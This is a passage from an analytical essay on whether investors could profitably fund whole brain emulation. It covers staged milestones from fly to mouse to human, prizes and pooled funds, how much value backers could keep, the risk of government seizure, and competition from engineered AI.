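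Safe Superintelligence is the most awkward case for step 3. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024 to build a safe superintelligence and nothing else. According to *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 智东西, the company has no revenue, keeps its research secret and doesn't plan to sell AI products soon. It had still raised $7bn by July 2026, when only 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn. Nvidia then agreed to invest too, reportedly $5bn. The deal should give the company ten times as much computing power within a year, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

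Other founders have raised money almost as easily. In 2026 Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1bn and AMI Labs $1.03bn, both soon after well-known researchers founded them. Emulate, a British company unrelated to brain emulation, makes world models, which are AI systems that predict how physical surroundings will behave. It was about a month old when it entered talks to raise up to $700m, according to *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026). The parties had not agreed terms when that report appeared in September 2026.

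Safe Superintelligence is about as close as a real company has come to UberTool, Hanson's imaginary firm with almost nothing to show investors. Other companies supplied much of the evidence its investors needed. OpenAI and Anthropic had already shown that large models work and that customers will pay for them, and Sutskever had helped invent several of the methods. Nvidia could also look at the company's secret research before it invested.

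SSI's lack of revenue is largely a choice, since a laboratory with a good model can begin selling access to it within weeks. An emulation company would have no such choice until its work was almost finished. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested in August that SSI's first product might be near. Nvidia has a further reason to be patient, because SSI will run its models on Nvidia's chips.

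These cases weaken the claim that investors need to see sales from the company they are funding. Investors may still need to see sales from some company doing similar work, and no emulation company has any.

### How emulation compares

Investors in drugs, fusion, quantum computing and AI wait different lengths of time for a return, but they rely on much the same conditions. The ventures have milestones that outsiders accept, and investors have a good chance of selling their stakes before the product is finished. Investors also know that customers will want the product. The ventures usually have some legal or practical protection against copying, and prospective investors can afford the total cost. The table applies these conditions to the three steps in Schons's plan for emulation.

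| Condition | Fly or young fish | Mouse | Human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed milestones | Some benchmarks, but no pass mark | Clear for the brain map, unclear for the emulation | Clear, if it can do a job |
| Stakes that backers can sell early | Few likely buyers | Perhaps to AI or drug companies | Easy once it works |
| Known demand | Almost none | Small | Very large, unless AI has already met it |
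| Legal protection | Patents on methods, but few sales to protect | The same | Today's patents will have expired |
| Cost within reach | Yes, about $100m | Yes, about $1bn | Only for the largest investors, at tens of billions |

Cost is not the main obstacle to a mouse emulation, which would take about as much money as Commonwealth raised in its latest round. A human emulation would be harder to finance. Even at $30bn, it would cost twice what the whole fusion industry has raised since 2021. But that is well under half of what Anthropic raised in its public offering, so stock market investors could supply the money if they were convinced.

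The milestones for brain emulation are improving. In March 2025 the team recording a young zebrafish's brain published the activity of 70,000 of its neurons to test how well brain models predict what the neurons do next. The scores can rank the models, but nobody knows what score a working emulation would need.

The price of mapping a neuron is a better measure for investors because they can track it from year to year. According to Schons, the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in the 1980s, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100. For rodents, proofreading alone has cost about $1,000 per neuron. The price would have to fall to $10 per neuron for a map of a whole mouse brain to cost about $1bn, and to one cent for a human one. But an investor who saw the price reach one cent still wouldn't know whether a model built from the map would work.

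Patents are a poor fit for such a long project. If a company patents a scanning method in 2026, the patent will expire in 2046, shortly before Schons expects the first human emulation. The company could charge mapping laboratories until then, but it would have no claim on the income from emulated workers. Whoever makes the final improvements would be in a much stronger position, particularly if the law let them own the resulting emulations.

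Emulation is weakest in demand and in its prospects for an early sale, which depend partly on demand. Gilead bought an unfinished drug because it was sure that patients with hepatitis C would want it. A large company has no similar reason to buy an unfinished emulation of a fly, unless it believes that the same team will later emulate a human.

### What a fly or a mouse would prove

How much a fly emulation should raise an investor's hopes depends on how easily a team could produce it with a method that would never work for people. If p is the chance of eventual success as it seemed beforehand, and f is the chance that a method doomed to fail in people would still produce the same result in flies, the new chance of success is

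p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

This assumes that any method that would work in people would also work in flies. If p is 10%, the chance of success rises to 25% when f is one-third, but only to 11% when f is 90%.

Eon's virtual fly is probably nearer the second case, because its body could already walk and groom before anyone attached a brain model. A better demonstration would be hard to get by accident. As Schons notes, fruit flies learn and have individual quirks. Some, for example, habitually turn left more often than right. Suppose a team scanned several flies and used its emulations to predict each one's habits, while another group kept the records of the real flies' behaviour secret. If the predictions were right, but became useless when the team scrambled the emulations' wiring, f would be low.

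Even that result would leave a gap between flies and mammals. Schons points out that each species often needs its own technical breakthroughs, and that fly neurons are much finer than those of mice. The fly stage might be most useful to investors as a way to find out which measurements matter. If a model needed only a few kinds of chemical label, the mouse estimate of $1bn would become much more reliable. If it needed hundreds, investors would have spent about $100m to learn that they should stop.

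A mouse emulation would be far stronger evidence. It would show that the method works in a mammal's brain and that researchers can infer how neurons behave from their structure, which the human project also depends on. Suppose it raised the chance of success from 25% to 50%. Much of the remaining risk would concern size and cost, since a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. Large investors are used to that kind of risk. They would still have to judge whether engineered AI would leave any work for a human emulation to do by the late 2040s, and even a perfect mouse emulation would not help them with that.

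### Prizes, purchase commitments and pooled funds

Emulation's first two steps are affordable but have few customers. Governments and foundations have several ways to create demand that the market doesn't.

A prize is the simplest arrangement, and one has already worked on a small scale. The Brain Preservation Foundation, an American charity, offered money to anyone who could preserve a whole mammal's brain well enough for its connections to remain traceable. A team from the company 21st Century Medicine won with a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018, after judges examined the tissue under electron microscopes. The two awards totaled little more than $100,000. The company already worked on preserving organs by freezing, so it didn't need the prize to cover all of its costs.

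A prize for a fly emulation would have to be much bigger. A team that spent $100m evenly over five years, with a 40% chance of winning and a 10% discount rate, would need a prize of about $305m to break even. If several teams entered, each would have a lower chance of winning and would want a larger prize. A prize is itself a threshold payoff, so the teams would still have to find investors willing to wait for it. But the sponsor pays nothing for failure and has to define success exactly, and for emulation an agreed definition might be as valuable as the money.

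An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5bn to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Drug companies were already close to having suitable vaccines, so the pledge mainly encouraged them to build enough factories. Microsoft's contract with Helion is a private commitment of the same kind.

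Connectomes would suit such a promise because the buyer could specify the species, the volume and the permitted error rate, then check samples on delivery. At Schons's highest estimates, five mouse connectomes would cost $600m in all, so a promise to pay $150m for each would leave the supplier a total of $150m for interest, risk and profit. The buyer could then release the maps for free, which scientists would welcome but no private customer would fund. A similar promise for a human emulation would persuade few suppliers, because they would have to spend billions of dollars and trust that the buyer would still be willing to pay 20 years later.

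Pooled funds spread the risk of failure across many projects. In 2012 the economist Andrew Lo and two colleagues proposed a fund of $5bn to $15bn that would hold many experimental cancer drugs. If a fund owned 100 drugs, each with an independent 7.9% chance of approval, the chance of all of them failing would be less than 0.03%. That low risk would let the fund borrow from pension funds and other cautious investors who would never finance one drug on its own.

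A pool of competing whole-brain projects wouldn't have this advantage, because the projects could all fail together. A pool of methods for separate problems would do better. Suppose emulation requires solving four problems, such as tracing, chemical labelling, recording and predicting activity from structure, and each method has a 30% chance of working. The chance of solving all four is less than 1% with one method per problem and 48% with five independent methods per problem.

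The fund would also keep the technologies needed for emulation under one owner. A company with an excellent way of labelling neurons can't benefit from emulation if nobody solves the recording problem, but a fund that owned successful solutions to all four problems could. It would have to support up to 20 teams, most of which would fail and few of which would have customers in the meantime. Its first contributors would probably have to be foundations or governments, as they were for fusion.

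## What a working emulation would be worth to its backers

Foundations and governments might pay for an emulated fly or a map of a mouse brain. A human emulation would probably also need investors, who would be paying for what it could earn. Those earnings could be enormous, but it is less clear how much would reach the backers, especially if engineered AI were already doing the same jobs.

### The value of copying a worker

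Training a surgeon takes about 30 years from birth and produces one surgeon. Hanson (2012) pointed out in a conference talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, that an owner would have to train an emulated worker only once and could then run millions of copies.

Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), also by Hanson, explains how emulations could speed up economic growth. Factories can make machines much faster than families can raise workers, so extra machines eventually add little because there aren't enough people to use them. If factories could also make the computers that run emulated workers, this limit would disappear. In the talk, Hanson suggested that the world economy, which now doubles roughly every 15 years, could double every month or faster.

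Emulations would be worth a lot even without such growth. People worldwide earn very roughly $60tn a year from work. If emulations did a tenth of that work at half the cost, they would save $3tn a year. At a 10% discount rate, a permanent saving of that size is worth $30tn. This is consistent with Hanson's 2008 forecast, reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, that exclusive rights to an emulation cheaper than most human workers would be worth "many trillions of dollars".

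Backers of the staged plan, from insect to mouse to human, needed a payoff of about $128bn at Schons's costs, or $1.2tn if the last two stages cost ten times as much. Both are far less than $30tn.

Hanson still didn't expect investors to pay as much as the prize could justify. He thought a project with a 1% chance of success might be worth a trillion dollars to society, but that nobody could persuade a group with that much money that the project was feasible, because there were "too many smart-looking idiots making crazy claims around".

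### The rush after the first success

Hanson forecasts that news of the first working emulation will attract enormous investment, even if the emulation is far too expensive to hire out. Early backers could sell their shares then. Suppose buyers thought the company had an even chance of being worth $1tn in ten years. At a 10% discount rate, they should be willing to pay about $193bn for it now, which is more than the $128bn the backers needed. The backers would therefore only have to wait for a convincing demonstration, which could come years before the company's first sale.

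The same news would attract rivals. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected competitors to copy the successful method quickly and doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead. If there were many methods, rivals would have to retool first and the lead would last longer.

Carl Shulman, who debated the forecast with Hanson, thought the leader could extend its lead by using emulated engineers to improve its emulations. In his model, s is the number of researcher-years already spent on the design, h is the amount of computing hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate

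ds/dt = h × e(s)

If e rises fast enough as s grows, each improvement supports more researchers and progress accelerates; otherwise, progress fades. A leader with ten times the hardware does ten times as much research with the same design.

Hanson replied that emulated engineers wouldn't be cheap even for their owner, because the company could have rented out every hour they spent on research. This is correct if rivals can rent similar engineers. But if the leader refuses to rent them out and nobody else has any, rivals can't buy that kind of research, and the leader has the advantage Shulman described while the secret lasts.

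The economist James Miller argued that a rival with a worse design could raise all the capital it wanted if investors expected it to make a profit eventually. Shulman agreed only if lenders could rely on the courts to enforce their contracts, and he doubted they could after such an upheaval.

### Building the first one at a loss

In *Billion Dollar Bots* (Miller, 2008), once an emulation can be built, many firms and rich individuals are willing to take a large loss to build the first one, for the prestige and a place in the history books.

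Miller imagined a group with $300m to spend on hardware. It would rent computing power at off-peak times instead of buying a computer. If 1,000 hours were enough to prove that the emulation worked, the group could rent hardware worth roughly $3bn for that time. The emulation might run at a tenth of human speed, so the test would cover about 100 hours of thought.

These figures are still about right. At $2.74 per chip-hour, $300m would rent about 110,000 H100s for 1,000 hours. Buying that many when they were new, at $25,000 to $30,000 each, would have cost about $3bn. djbinder's central estimate is much lower, at 20,000 chips, which would cost only $55m to rent for 1,000 hours. If the estimate is even roughly right, the price of computing no longer prevents a demonstration. Plenty of rich people could pay for one if they had a suitable scan and a model of how the brain's cells work.

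Prestige could motivate investors to fund the final step toward a working brain emulation, when success is close. It is a weak motive for funding the research before that, which might cost tens of billions of dollars over two decades, and the people who paid for the early years might not be the ones remembered for it.

Miller expected that after a first success, everyone would see that cheaper computing would eventually make emulations affordable, and governments would devote trillions of dollars to building them. He argued that the American and Chinese militaries might both prefer to go slowly for safety, but each would be better off racing, whatever the other did. Hanson objected that Miller was assuming a total war, and that there need not be a race to win.

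### Which part is missing last

IBM once announced a simulation of a billion neurons and 10 trillion connections, more than a cat's brain has. It ran 100 times slower than real time. In *Bad Emulation Advance*, Hanson accepted that this was big news for emulation but called it bad news. He complained that the American defence research agency, which was paying for brain-like computer chips, was "funding exactly the wrong research".

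Hanson wanted cheap computing to arrive last, after scanning and models of brain cells. If it did, the first emulations would be expensive and would take over jobs slowly as their costs fell, because computing improves steadily and many companies supply it. If scanning came last, the first team to succeed might fill most jobs with copies of one person, unless it had already made deals with other teams. Hanson thought it would be worst for cell modelling to come last, as he also said in the 2011 debate. *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* therefore favours speeding up cell modelling most and scanning somewhat less, and weakly favours delaying computing.

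The order in which the necessary technologies arrive also matters to investors. If a $4bn scan were the only thing missing, ten companies could put in $400m each and agree in advance how to share the result, much like the consortium Hanson predicted.

If a cell model were missing, the companies wouldn't know how much to promise or for how long. Suppose a laboratory spends c dollars a year looking for it, with the same chance h of finding it each year, and success is worth V. Ignoring the short delay before the prize arrives, another year of searching is worthwhile if

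h × V > c

With a prize of $128bn and a budget of $1bn a year, a yearly chance of success (h) of 1% would be enough to justify the spending. An unpredictable date alone therefore doesn't rule out investment. But nobody knows h, and every year without success is a reason to lower the estimate.

The lack of a model also discourages investment in everything else. At 10% interest, investors who paid $4bn for a scan and then waited five years for a model would have tied up the equivalent of $6.4bn. They would do better to wait until the modellers finish, so the modellers would have to find funding elsewhere.

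The modellers would also have trouble owning what they found. A company can keep a brain scan private, but a rule for how neurons change with experience is a fact about nature, and any laboratory that learns it can use it.

### How much of the value would leak away

The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that markets underfund basic research. His later *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"* explains that such research makes other inventions possible, but nobody can predict which ones. The company that pays for a discovery may therefore have no way to profit from its most valuable use.

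Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why information is hard to sell. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. A buyer who pays can reproduce it at little cost and become a competitor. Using the information in a product reveals part of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs.

Patents solve only part of this. In Arrow's example, tests show that a metal resists high heat. The discoverer would have to charge everyone who used the metal for that reason, and every inventor whom the discovery prompted to test similar metals. No practical law would let the discoverer identify them all. Nelson later acknowledged that companies can patent some basic research, but thought it better for the results to be public.

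Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated how much of the value they create innovators keep. NBER's summary of the study, *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), puts the share at about 2.2%. Innovators capture roughly 7% at first, and competition and imitation then erode their profits by 20% a year. Hanson, in *Inventors Two Cents*, doubted that the share was so low but still expected it to be well below the full value.

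An emulation company with a one-year lead might keep only a small share of the value it creates. If an invention produces the same benefit every year forever, the first year accounts for about 9% of its total value at a 10% discount rate. A company that kept half the benefit in that year and nothing afterwards would capture about 4.5% of the total. The table shows how much value an emulation would have to create for its backers to break even.

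| Share that backers keep | Value needed at Schons's costs | Value needed if the mouse and human stages cost ten times as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $256bn | $2.4tn |
| 4.5% | $2.8tn | $27tn |
| 2.2% | $5.8tn | $55tn |

If the $30tn estimate is right, the backers could lose most of the value to others and still make money at Schons's costs. At ten times those costs, they would barely break even with a 4.5% share and would lose money with a 2.2% share.

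Emulation might be easier to keep from competitors than most inventions. Its owner could keep the brain files on its own computers and sell only the work. Yudkowsky noted that many companies already do this with their software. Shulman suggested selling music, games and books online without revealing that emulations had made them. Emulated engineers also couldn't take their employer's secrets to a rival unless the law let them leave. The first people scanned might be hard to displace, since their copies could fill most jobs before a rival scanned anyone.

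But if several companies sold equally good emulated workers, they would compete on price. Hanson expects wages to fall until they barely cover the cost of running an emulation, according to *Q&A with Robin Hanson* from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. If each emulation still needed thousands of chips, most of what customers paid would go to chip suppliers.

Arrow's paper also suggests that the companies best able to finance emulation may have little reason to do so. A monopolist already earning a profit of P from an older product gains only P′ − P from an invention that replaces it and earns P′, while a newcomer with the same invention gains all of P′. AI companies aren't monopolies, so the effect would be weaker. But a company already making $50bn a year from automated office work would gain only $10bn a year from emulations that took over the same work and made $60bn.

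Knowledge that spreads beyond its original funders can also attract investors. *Venture Capital Response to Government-Funded Basic Science* (Rezaei and Yao, 2024) compared startups that had neuroscience patents with other startups before and after the BRAIN Initiative began. Afterwards, the neuroscience startups raised more money, at higher valuations, and more of them made a profit for their investors. They also filed more patents and were more likely to have academic scientists in senior jobs.

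Public spending on cell modelling might have a similar effect. But venture funds usually last 10 to 12 years, about half the time Schons's plan would take, so the public money would have to cover roughly the first decade.

### Whether the backers could keep control

Shulman thought that if a company developed a cheap emulation, governments would use national security laws to take it. Emulated workers could push wages below what people need to live on and upset the military balance. They would soon outnumber everyone else, so democracies would have to deny them the vote or hand them power. Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood this would leave the technology in private hands.

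A company could try to keep its success secret, but then it couldn't show investors what they were buying. Shulman also questioned whether the company's owners would want to sell emulated labour at all. Profit would be a poor reason to sell it if doing so would soon overturn the economic system in which that profit had value.

Hanson answered that emulation would mainly be a cheaper way to get work done, unlike nuclear weapons, which are good only for war. Countries and companies would adopt it because they would profit from it, as they do other technologies that lower costs.

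If the government seized a working emulation, it might compensate the backers, though it would have a strong say in the price. When the United States took control of nuclear technology in 1946, Congress revoked private patents on atomic weapons but promised to compensate their owners. If emulation's backers thought there was an even chance of getting nothing, they would need twice as large a prize to justify investing.

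The law might also prevent backers from owning emulated people. Hanson wrote that emulations might be illegal or might be slaves of their makers. They might also be free people who rented their computers and faced eviction if they couldn't pay, or free people who started life in debt. He thought his economic predictions would hold in any of these cases.

Backers could earn far more from an emulation they owned than from one that was legally free. If an emulation earned $100 an hour and cost $20 an hour to run, its owner would keep $80. If it were free to choose between competing computer suppliers, the backers might get little more than their $20 cost. Even if it owed them money, it could resign or challenge the debt in court.

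Some people would want to ban emulated workers because they consider it abominable to create people who earn only enough to exist. Hanson predicted that a ban would create a huge black market, but a publicly traded company could hardly collect trillions of dollars from that market.

Shulman also doubted that the emulations would cooperate. In his example, millions of copies of a programmer called Alice work in a data centre and specialise in one programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of Bob can do the work more cheaply. The Alices can no longer pay for their computers, so their owner plans to delete them. Shulman thought they might resist, with help from other emulations who expected the same treatment. He expected owners to lose their property unless they had a reliable way to make emulations obey.

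In the 2012 talk, Hanson suggested that an owner could retire unwanted emulations by running them at a thousandth of normal speed, for about a thousandth of the cost. He also pointed out that societies don't kill retired people and take their savings, partly because doing so would threaten institutions everyone else relies on. That might protect ordinary savers in an emulation economy, but it offers less reassurance to whoever owns the computers the Alices run on.

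### If AI already does the work

These estimates all assume that emulations would compete with people. djbinder argues that emulations would arrive after AI that can do most intellectual work, and would have to compete with that AI instead.

djbinder estimates that the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Even if future models needed 100 chips each, the same hardware could run 200 of them. All the world's AI chips at the end of 2026, equivalent to about 40 million H100s, could run only about 2,000 emulations.

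Cheaper chips wouldn't remove this disadvantage, because AI would use them too. Let n be the number of chips each worker needs and s its speed, with E for emulation and A for AI. For work of the same quality, the emulation is cheaper only if

n_E / s_E < n_A / s_A

Cheaper chips reduce the cost of emulation and AI by the same proportion, so they don't help emulation compete with AI. If an AI model needs 16 chips and works at the same speed as the emulation, engineers have to make the emulation 1,250 times more efficient to match it. An investor who waits for computing to become cheap enough for an emulation to undercut human wages may find that AI has become cheaper too.

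djbinder accepts that engineers might simplify an emulation a great deal, perhaps by training a smaller model to imitate it. But the brain evolved under tight limits on energy and chemistry, and much of its activity has nothing to do with abstract thought. A faithful copy would inherit those inefficiencies, while AI developers can design around them. Tyler, in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, similarly expects engineering to make the brain one of the first components to become redundant.

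Emulations would then be worth only the value they added to what AI already provided. In the $30tn example, emulations halved the cost of a tenth of the world's work. If AI had already halved that cost, emulations at the same price would save customers nothing.

Hanson had answered this kind of argument years earlier. He observed that old technologies often survive beside new ones. People still walk despite having cars, and still build with wood despite having steel. He argued that emulations might win back many jobs that people had lost to computers, because paid intellectual work is very varied and emulations would run on the same fast-improving hardware as AI. He thought most of his predictions about an emulation economy would still be relevant even if emulations earned only 10% of world income.

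Ten percent of world income is about $11.5tn a year. If competition left the backers with a profit of only 2% on that, they would earn $230bn a year, worth about $2.3tn. An investor who gave this outcome a 5% chance would value it at $115bn, a little less than the $128bn the backers needed. The investment would break even at a chance of about 5.6%, so Hanson's reply could justify investing even if he were probably wrong.

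But recent AI progress has weakened Hanson's reasons for expecting emulations to remain competitive. He thought matching the brain at what it does best would take unrealistically large investments for a long time. AI companies now invest on that scale, and their customers' spending helps justify more. Hanson also expected AI to advance through many separate tools, but the best-selling models can each do a wide range of work. djbinder's forecast fits these developments better, which leaves emulations mainly with work that customers specifically want a human mind to do.

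### Customers who want to survive

AI can't easily replace an emulation for a customer who hopes to live on as one. In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, Hanson notes that emulations who aren't poor never have to die. He adds that if making an emulation really kills the original person, this would be a reason for delay. Customers would have to decide whether the emulation would be them or only a copy, though someone who was already dying would have less to lose.

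The market for survival would be very different from the market for labour, because each customer would need a new scan, whereas an employer could copy one good scan. djbinder estimates that scanning a human brain would cost about $4bn even with the cheaper method. Running the emulation continuously at natural speed would cost another $480m a year at present prices.

If 20 people signed up and the company made a 20% profit on its costs, it would earn $16bn from the scans and $1.9bn a year from running the emulations. That yearly income would be worth another $19bn if the emulations ran forever. The $35bn total is about a quarter of the $128bn prize that ordinary investors would need.

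The same 20 people could instead pay for the research themselves. Schons's low estimate of $30bn comes to $1.5bn each, and they wouldn't need a profit if they thought the research would save their lives. Rivals who copied the method wouldn't hurt them and might make it cheaper. Their main problem would be age, because a 65-year-old who contributed today would be 87 by the time Schons expects the first human emulation. That emulation would probably combine data from many people, so preserving a particular person would take longer.

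Customers could have their brains preserved after death to wait for emulation. A company could sell this service long before any emulation worked, which makes it a possible exception to step 2. In 2018 the startup Nectome, whose co-founder had led the prize-winning work on preserving rabbit and pig brains, took refundable $10,000 deposits from 25 people.

Demand for brain preservation has been small so far. Cryonics organisations, which freeze the dead in the hope of reviving them, have preserved fewer than a thousand people since 1967. A working animal emulation might persuade many more to pay for preservation, but the income would go mainly to companies that preserve brains, and they could stay in business without learning to emulate one.

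### A long halt to AI development

If governments stopped AI development because they thought it too dangerous, emulation might have time to catch up. djbinder considers this the strongest case for investing in emulation, but guesses there is only about a 1% chance that countries will agree on a halt and emulations will prove useful. The guess is about a future in which superintelligent AI is already close and existing AI could help build emulations in about a year.

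A halt today would leave people to do most of the work, and Schons's plan would take about 22 years. If the halt had a 5% chance of ending each year, it would have a 32% chance of lasting that long. If the yearly chance of ending were 10%, its chance of lasting 22 years would be only 10%. If emulation were worthless to its backers whenever the halt ended early, the required prize would rise from $128bn to about $400bn in the first case and $1.3tn in the second.

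A halt would also help because engineers and investors would look for other projects, and chips might become cheaper if AI companies stopped training new models. If the rent for an H100 fell back to its October 2025 level of $1.70 an hour, an hour of emulated work would cost $34,000 instead of $54,800. But AI companies could presumably keep selling their existing models, so emulations would still face some competition.

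The halt would also have to exempt emulation, but a government worried about machines that could outnumber people, take their jobs and upset the military balance would have much the same reasons to stop emulation too.
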